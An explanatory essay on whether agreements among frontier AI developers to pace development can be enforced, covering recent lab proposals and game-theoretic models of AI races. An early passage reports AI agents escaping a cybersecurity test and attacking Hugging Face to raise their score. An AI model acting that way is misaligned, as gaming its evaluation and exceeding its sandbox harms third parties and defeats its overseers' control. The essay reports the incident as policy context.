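# Can agreements among competing AI developers be enforced? What formal models show

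## What is being proposed, and what would it mean to enforce it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, compete to build them. Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have urged these developers to slow down together so that safety work can keep up, and in 2026 the heads of several of the companies began making similar calls. A pacing agreement is an agreement among rivals, which could be companies or governments, to limit the speed of AI development, whether by a short delay or a full pause.

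Under any such proposal, a developer that slows down while its rivals race (continue at full speed whatever the risk) may lose its customers and its lead, and no developer can easily see what happens inside a competitor's data centres. An agreement is enforceable when the parties have enough reason to comply despite these problems. A government or a court can provide that reason. The parties can also provide it themselves, if each would respond to a breach in a way that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

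### What the developers have asked for

The current round of proposals followed an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to raise their score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development while society prepared, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

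On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he was convinced of this need because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had revealed a kind of misbehaviour that could be catastrophic in more capable agents. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had.

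Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, since antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Third, democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

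Amodei ranked the possible agreements between governments from easy to hard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by common testing of models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a general slowdown or pause. He compares the speed limit to the treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent, arguing that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety. The argument works if both sides slow by about the same amount, which neither can take on trust.

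Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as adding that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, who also wanted companies to set voluntary standards during the slower process of lawmaking.

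By 30 November Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an early outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of one that proved too dangerous. The law would also require embedded evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), a speed limit would make developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in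 part because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access since mid-October, and the company will wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to improve later ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It has also delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continues. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on everyone, of 60 to 90 days. There may be technical reasons for the gap, but it is also what one would expect of a company whose rivals are free to keep going. Amodei thinks only a law can secure wide compliance, according to the UA.News report.

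OpenAI published its proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI asks other leading developers to make the same commitment. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as an argument for common standards.

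AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Congress had reached no consensus on any of this by early December. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which would need enforcing as much as a speed limit would.

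### From promise to law

These proposals range from promises to draft laws, and *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out options between the two. Under its scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. Once notified, the other developers do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes only after the developers have analysed the danger, added safeguards and met certain safety thresholds.

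Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which form a scale:

- **Voluntary:** each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so.
- **Agreed among developers:** the participants commit to one another in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- **Run through a shared auditor:** one body tests the models of several developers, and all of them have agreed to pause if any model fails.
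- **Required by law:** the state obliges developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

The promise is much the same at every point on this scale, but the consequences of breaking it vary. Alaga and Schuett write that by default nobody monitors or enforces the scheme, so it depends on goodwill. Developers can strengthen it with a whistleblower programme, or by giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. If they bind themselves by contract, they may be liable for a breach, and breaking a statute would probably bring fines and penalties. A shared auditor can also tell all its clients about a failed test, so competitors need not talk to one another directly.

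Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delayed training run belong at the voluntary end, and Amodei's five principles at the legal end. OpenAI's call for matching commitments would become an agreement among developers if others took it up. The embedded evaluators are harder to place. If several companies admit the same team, it begins to resemble a shared auditor, and Altman has said that OpenAI will follow Anthropic's example. But Amodei gives the evaluators the task of verifying and reporting, whereas under coordinated pausing a failed test at one company obliges the others to stop. Giving evaluators badges and laptops does not create that obligation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that until companies fix their measures and publish them, independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

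Alaga and Schuett set no threshold for how dangerous a capability must be and no test for when two models count as similar. OpenAI proposes to address a gap of this kind partly with perplexity, a score that is lower the better a model guesses what comes next in a text, and partly with other tests. A common number would help because nobody can prove a breach without a way to measure it. But perplexity measures danger only indirectly, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something the others would have wanted to stop.

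### Four meanings of "enforceable"

People who disagree about whether a pacing agreement is enforceable often mean different things by "enforceable." One meaning is **detection**, or whether a breach would be discovered. Amodei has this in mind when he calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. Another is **punishment**, which requires someone who can make the violator worse off, such as a regulator that can levy fines, a contract partner who can sue, or a rival who can go back to racing.

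**Credibility** is the separate question of whether a party with the power to punish would use it. A government may have a law that lets it shut down its leading developer, but may find that doing so would give the lead to a foreign competitor. If the developer foresees this, the law will not deter it. The last question is **participation**, or whether the parties would join at all, knowing how the agreement will treat them. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that a slowdown is possible in theory, but that the necessary coordination between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Her doubt is about whether the parties would join, so better inspectors would not resolve it.

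An agreement can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, evaluators may discover a breach that nobody has the authority to punish. Strong enforcement can also reduce participation, because a state or company that would accept a loose promise may refuse intrusive inspections and heavy fines.

### The choice in numbers

*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a numerical example simple enough to check by hand. Gan had in mind Plan A, a proposal for a verified pause between the United States and China. In the example, two governments, A and B, each choose whether to pause or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

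| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs follow from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each side and strategic control is worth another 4. The sides split the value of control evenly unless only one races, in which case the racer gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one races, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

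These numbers are illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. His players are also governments, whereas a company would be racing for a commercial prize. Only the order of the four payoffs can carry over to developers, if they rank the four outcomes the same way.

If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. If they play only once, with no later round in which to retaliate, both race and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. A game with this order of payoffs is a **prisoner's dilemma**.

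The outcome in which both race is also a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. A side that switched to pausing would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. No other outcome in the table is an equilibrium. If both pause, either can gain 0.7 by racing, and if only one pauses, it can gain 0.4 by joining the race. Altman and Amodei may well mean it when they say they would like the industry to slow down, but we can infer little from their statements about what either company would do without an agreement that changes the payoffs.

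Amodei would object that the table leaves out the rewards of restraint. In Part 2 he describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. Adding a reward of more than 0.7 for pausing to the table would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. But he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he does not estimate which force is larger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to stay in front to set a good example also draws others into the race. Amodei now asks for a law, which suggests that he does not expect the rewards to be enough.

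An agreement is **incentive compatible** when complying, or reporting truthfully, is each party's best choice. A promise to pause with no enforcement fails this test, because a side that races while the other pauses gets 3.2, which is 0.7 more than the 2.5 it gets if both pause. If an enforcer takes 1.0 from the lone racer, that side gets only 2.2, and keeping the promise becomes the better choice. If the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, the average penalty falls to 0.5, the lone racer can expect 2.7, and the promise fails again. The rival can also impose the penalty. With these payoffs, a side that discovers a breach in time gets 0.6 if it keeps pausing and 1.0 if it returns to racing, so its threat to restart is credible. The side that broke the agreement then gets 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it hoped for.

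The **participation constraint** requires that each party do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. In Gan's game, both sides race if either refuses, so staying out is worth 1.0. Joining is worth 2.5 before the cost of inspections, so each side would accept a cost of up to 1.5. At a cost of 1.6, it would be left with 0.9 and would refuse. But if the other side would pause even after a refusal, staying out is worth 3.2, and neither side would join for 2.5. A developer that wants its rivals to sign therefore has a reason to make its own restraint conditional on theirs. Anthropic attached no such condition to its 14-day wait or its delayed training run, though both are far smaller than the full pause in the table.

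## Why would a developer break an agreement it wants everyone to keep?

With the payoffs in Gan's example, a party that signs in good faith and fears a catastrophe as much as anyone can still have a reason to break the agreement. For each of the four payoffs, Gan takes what a party would hold if it survives, multiplies it by the chance that no catastrophe happens, and subtracts the cost of racing or pausing.

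Let Y be the value a side puts on survival, Z the extra value of strategic control, and χ the share of control it holds when the two sides make the same choice. Racing costs c and pausing costs d. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither side races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. The payoffs to one side are then:

- **Both pause:** (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- **It races alone:** (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
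- **Both race:** (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- **It pauses while the other races:** (1 − p₁)Y − d

With Gan's numbers, a developer that races alone gains more from taking the rival's half of control than it loses from the added danger, so its expected value before costs rises from 2.7 to 4.0. Subtracting the extra 0.6 cost of racing leaves a net gain of 0.7. The rival is 1.9 worse off because it loses its share of control and faces the added danger. Together the two are 1.2 worse off, but the racer has no reason to count the rival's loss.

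In a companion paper about competing companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan identifies three obstacles to slowing down. Developers discount later rewards, ignore the danger they impose on others, and want to win the contest. A developer with no rivals would still discount later rewards, so an agreement among rivals mainly helps with the other two.

### When the temptation goes and the distrust stays

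Suppose that racing alone is more dangerous than Gan's example assumes. The lone racer's payoff is 5 × (1 − p₁) − 0.8, which equals 2.5 when p₁ is 34 percent. Above that, racing against a rival that pauses no longer pays. Here is the table with p₁ at 36 percent and everything else unchanged:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.44, 2.4 |
| **A races** | 2.4, 0.44 | 1.0, 1.0 |

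A now does best to pause if B pauses, but still does best to race if B races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both sides prefer the first. Game theorists call this a **stag hunt**, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one could leave and catch a hare.

In a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat a partner who complies. A party breaks the agreement because it fears that the other is about to, and even a mild fear can be enough. When p₁, the risk from a single racer, is 36 percent, A gains only 0.1 by matching B's pause and loses 0.56 by pausing while B races, so it should pause only if it is at least 85 percent sure that B will pause. Gan assumes that one racer is never more dangerous than two, which caps p₁ at 40 percent in this example. Even at 40 percent, A has to be two-thirds sure.

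The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma need different remedies. In a stag hunt, an inspector who can show each side that the other has paused removes the reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone does not work, because a side that is certain its rival has paused still gains 0.7 by racing. Preventing this also requires a penalty for racing or a rival who responds to it.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two games the developers are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange at the start, and in its model, too, developers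 face a problem of competition when risk is low and one of coordination when risk is high. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer describes a stag hunt. But a developer that meant to race would have reason to give the same answer, because in both tables a racer does much better when its rival pauses.

The 34 percent threshold also depends on a mutual pause being fairly safe. If the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause were 24 percent instead of 10 percent, the pause would be worth only 2.08, and a developer racing alone at 34 percent risk would again do better than by pausing. A developer is restrained by how much its own choice changes the odds of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes a case where its choice makes no difference to those odds. Catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the comparison that decides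 when to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race.

More danger can change the game in a third way, by turning it into **chicken**. This happens if the risk when both sides race rises above about 53 percent and Gan's other original numbers stay the same. A side then does better to keep pausing when its rival races, although it would still race if its rival paused. Each side hopes to be the one that races, and neither can credibly threaten to race if the other does.

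### How much is it worth to be first?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, express the boundary between temptation and distrust as one inequality. Their report for the research organisation RAND models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. The countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

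If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the AI, or a war between great powers.

If a country's rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. If the rival is already accelerating, the country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating restores its even chance of being first at no further loss.

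Suppose, with invented numbers, that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains a country 2 before subtracting c. Two countries at the baseline get 6 each. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7, so it has a reason to break the agreement. If c is 3, it gets only 5, so it will keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other country to do the same. Raising the value of second place can also remove the incentive to accelerate. With c still at 1, raising that value from 2 to 7 cuts the gain from accelerating to 0.75, which is less than c. A promise to share the benefits of AGI could therefore partly replace a penalty, if countries believed the promise.

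The inequality is simple partly because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. In Gan's example, a second racer doubles the risk, from 20 to 40 percent. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those they would relax, along with the assumption that both countries see the same risks and benefits. I expect the second assumption to matter a great deal in practice, because people who work on AI disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. If one party thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first is tempted to cheat and has to be deterred, while the second fears being cheated and only needs reassurance.

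The players are governments, which are assumed to be able to direct the companies. A repeated version of the game also counts what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives.

### Cutting a little safety at a time

Developers usually have options between racing and stopping, such as testing a model for three weeks instead of four. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this kind of decision long before today's companies were competing.

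In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is **enmity**. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

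In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

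With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team settles at a safety level of 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions, a safety level of 1. But if one team stayed at 1, the other would do best by quietly cutting its safety level slightly, to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff to about 0.54. The rival then has reason to cut a little further, and Armstrong and colleagues describe the teams reaching the bad equilibrium through a series of such small steps.

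Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case only weak teams skimp, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

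Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that has no idea where it stands takes the same precautions whether it is strong or weak, but a team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Its safety level equals that lead divided by e, so a narrow lead results in a dangerous AI. Further disclosure is not always harmful, however. In the bottom row, two less hostile teams are safer when all capabilities are public than when each knows only its own.

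This is a problem for anyone who wants outside evaluators inside every company, because evaluators could reveal who is ahead. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety once, without being able to see or respond to what the others chose. Evaluators who report on precautions as well as capability would show each company how careful the others are being.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). The competitors in their model also divide their effort between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. According to Gan, they mainly ask how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. A race is decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*,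 the best score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. Competitors who learn that they are far apart can relax, while those who learn that they are almost level cut their precautions to get ahead. Whether openness helps on balance depends on how decisive the race is. Under a pacing agreement, publishing test results may therefore be safe when one developer is far ahead but risky when several are almost level, unless the agreement also limits what developers do with the knowledge.

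### Why companies might ask for rules

The models so far leave out the market. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models companies that divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every company whichever one causes it. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

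Their main condition is a critical market size, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a larger market, the expected value of achieving it is negative, but the companies race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a company that drops out while the others race will suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning matches the right-hand column of Gan's table, where a side facing a racer gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing.

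The same cutoff determines what happens when a regulator limits computing power. Giving each company more computing power always brings AGI sooner. Above the cutoff it also makes AGI more dangerous, so a limit both buys time and improves safety. Below the cutoff, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more computing power makes AGI safer, so a limit delays AGI but raises the chance of disaster. This is plausibly because a company that expects to profit from AGI has more to lose from a disaster, and puts enough of any extra computing power into safety to lower the risk. A handful of companies build frontier models today, but it is hard to say which side of the cutoff they are on. A government would need some idea of this before choosing to slow them down by limiting chips.

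The paper also helps to explain why companies that spend billions on racing ask for laws to slow it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be public-spirited, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the payoff table, each side gets 2.5 if a law makes both pause and 1.0 if both race. So a company can consistently lobby for that law and race until it passes. A large company might also like regulation for less admirable reasons. The paper finds that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and the companies that remained could benefit from that conclusion.

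More surprisingly, the model implies that if one company can first commit convincingly to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This can't happen in Gan's table, where a side whose rival pauses does best to race at full speed. But when companies can choose any mix of speed and safety, a company can accept a slightly slower pace if its rival slows slightly. This makes Anthropic's 14-day wait look more useful, provided that competitors believe it will last. The effect depends on a strong commitment, and a wait that a company can cancel when it likes is a weak one.

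Economic models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, adding players makes the group less reckless, and the main danger comes from having a second competitor at all. Whether a given level of activity can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference presumably comes from how the two models are set up. A case for merging AI companies for safety should not rest on either model alone.

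### Is the dilemma assumed?

Critics object that these models assume the dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the outcomes form a prisoner's dilemma if one ranks them as advocates of racing do, but they reject that ranking. In their view, racing increases several kinds of risk, its benefits may be smaller than people think, and it makes opponents more likely to race. Someone who accepts these claims would not want to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection in its title and gives readers sliders to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

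The objection is fair to Gan's game, where the order of the payoffs is an explicit assumption. His formulas show how much his result depends on this assumption. With his risks and costs unchanged, the value of survival left at 1, and only the value of control varied, racing alone beats a mutual pause only if control is worth more than 2. Racing against a rival that races beats pausing only if control is worth more than about 2.7. Gan uses 4. A government that valued control at 1.5 would pause whatever its rival did, and would need no agreement.

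Abraham and colleagues have a better answer, since their inequality shows when the dilemma arises and when it does not. But they do not estimate the quantities in it, so a reader who thinks c is large can accept the whole model and conclude that the problem is distrust.

*Racing to the Precipice* derives the temptation from the race itself, without ranking the outcomes in advance. A team gains by cutting its precautions, but only if doing so gives it enough of an advantage. If μ is at least en, ignorant teams take full precautions without any agreement, whether there are two of them or twenty. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, the strength of the temptation depends on how decisive the race is, which is also a fact about the technology that somebody would have to find out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can explain why companies race even when AGI has a negative expected value, but they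 assume that companies see enormous value in being first. That assumption about companies is easier to believe than Gan's figure for governments, given what investors are paying for a share in the leading companies.

I think the critics are right that nobody has shown developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. But an agreement could still be difficult. Both sides can end up racing in a stag hunt too, and a developer that cannot tell which game its rivals think they are playing has good reason to be wary of them.

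Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about provoking opponents challenges the assumption that both sides choose once and at the same moment, as well as the ranking of outcomes. Under that assumption, A's decision cannot influence B's. But real developers watch each other's releases month after month and adjust. If B soon discovered that A was racing and started racing too, A would keep its advantage only briefly.

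## When can rivals hold each other to an agreement without an outside enforcer?

In Gan's table, a side that races while the other pauses gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, and the game ends before the other side can respond. If the two sides instead play the same game repeatedly, and each learns at the end of a round what the other did, either can punish the other's breach in the next round.

The simplest response is a **grim trigger**. Each side pauses as long as everyone has paused so far, and after any breach it races for ever. Let δ be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the current one, so that 0 means it ignores the future and 1 means it values both equally. A side that always complies gets 2.5 in every round. A side that breaches gets 3.2 once and 1.0 in every round after that. Complying pays at least as well if

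2.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.2 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32. The weight δ combines patience with the chance that there will be another round at all. A side that does not discount the future will therefore comply if it sees at least a 32 percent chance that the game goes on.

The threat is also credible, because if one side races, the other does better by racing too. Game theorists call an equilibrium **subgame-perfect** when its threats would be worth carrying out if the time came, and the grim trigger meets this condition.

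The calculation so far ignores that a catastrophe would end all later rounds. Including this with Gan's probabilities raises the threshold only from 0.318 to 0.322, because the risk of catastrophe lowers the long-run value of both the pause and the race that follows a breach, and the two effects nearly cancel. A bigger concern is that Gan did not write his payoffs as income per round. His game covers the decisions at a single review date, and once a secret advance has succeeded, nobody gets a chance to punish it.

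The general result behind the grim trigger is the **folk theorem**. If a game has no known last round and the players are patient enough, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets, on average, more than the others could hold it down to. In the table that minimum is 1.0, which a side can always get by racing. A permanent pause gives both sides well over 1.0. So does taking turns racing alone, which averages 1.9 each, and so does an arrangement in which B always pauses and A races every fourth round, which gives A about 2.7 and B about 2.0. The theorem shows that self-enforcing agreements can exist, but the parties would still have to settle which one to adopt.

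For rivals to hold each other to an agreement, the last round must also be unknown. If both sides know that round ten is the last, neither fears a response to what it does then, so both race. Since both will race in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

### When any round could be the last

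AGI would be a one-time event, so Abraham and colleagues replace the standard repeated game with one that can end in any round. In each round, two countries choose between the baseline pace and the accelerated one. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, so each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play continues. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

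Call the interim return C if both keep to the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. As before, A and B are the values of first and second place, x is the slower country's chance of being first, and c is the shared harm from acceleration. A grim trigger holds the countries to the baseline if

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is the loss from a breach, which includes the shared harm and the interim returns that both countries lose by racing from then on. The right side is the immediate gain from a breach, which is better odds if AGI arrives this round and one round of extra returns if it does not.

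The earlier example, in which first place is worth 10, second place 2, x is 0.25 and c is 1, is a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. A repeated version adds invented interim returns of 1 if both countries keep to the baseline, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 for a lone accelerator. The trigger then works when p is above one half, so the agreement holds as long as each round is more likely than not to pass without AGI. If the countries could not respond to each other and had to keep one pace until AGI arrived, neither would choose the baseline at any value of p.

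When p is very high, whether the agreement holds depends almost entirely on whether C is larger than D, meaning that countries earn more each round before AGI arrives if both go slowly. There is reason to doubt this, because a company that sells access to its newest models would expect faster development to bring in more money, at least until something goes wrong. If mutual acceleration paid 1.2 a round in the example instead of 0.5, no value of p would sustain the agreement. The model also assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round whether or not the countries accelerate, which is an odd assumption for a race. If acceleration brought AGI closer, a breach would leave less time to punish it.

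### Two companies and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that faster development raises everyone's profits. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace with no government involved.

Each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that the frontier stays level with the threshold.

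There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a **hazard rate**, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability Aᵢ and a rival at Aⱼ earns profits at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

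The paper's first theorem covers strategies that respond only to the current position: the two capabilities and the threshold. It has two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). Suppose two companies are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by this amount, but they face the hazard. When the hazard is below the cutoff, both do better racing than pacing. A company that races also does at least as well as if both raced, whatever its rival does, because a rival that holds back leaves it with higher profits and the same danger. So no equilibrium has the companies pacing forever from this starting point.

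The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. Suppose one company is ahead, exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader alone determines the danger. Racing adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its profits. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader does better to slow down for a while, even though its rival never will. Above the cutoff, therefore, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to race in all circumstances. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

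To check this by hand, suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above safety, and let α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate r = 3. The cutoffs are then λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Payoffs here are multiples of current profits. If two level companies both race, each gets 1/(r − α + β + λ), or 1/(2 + λ). If both pace, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4. If a leader is so far ahead that its rival never catches up, it gets 1/(r + β − gα), or about 0.333, by pacing while the rival races.

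| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing, and no permanent pacing |
| **0.8** | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
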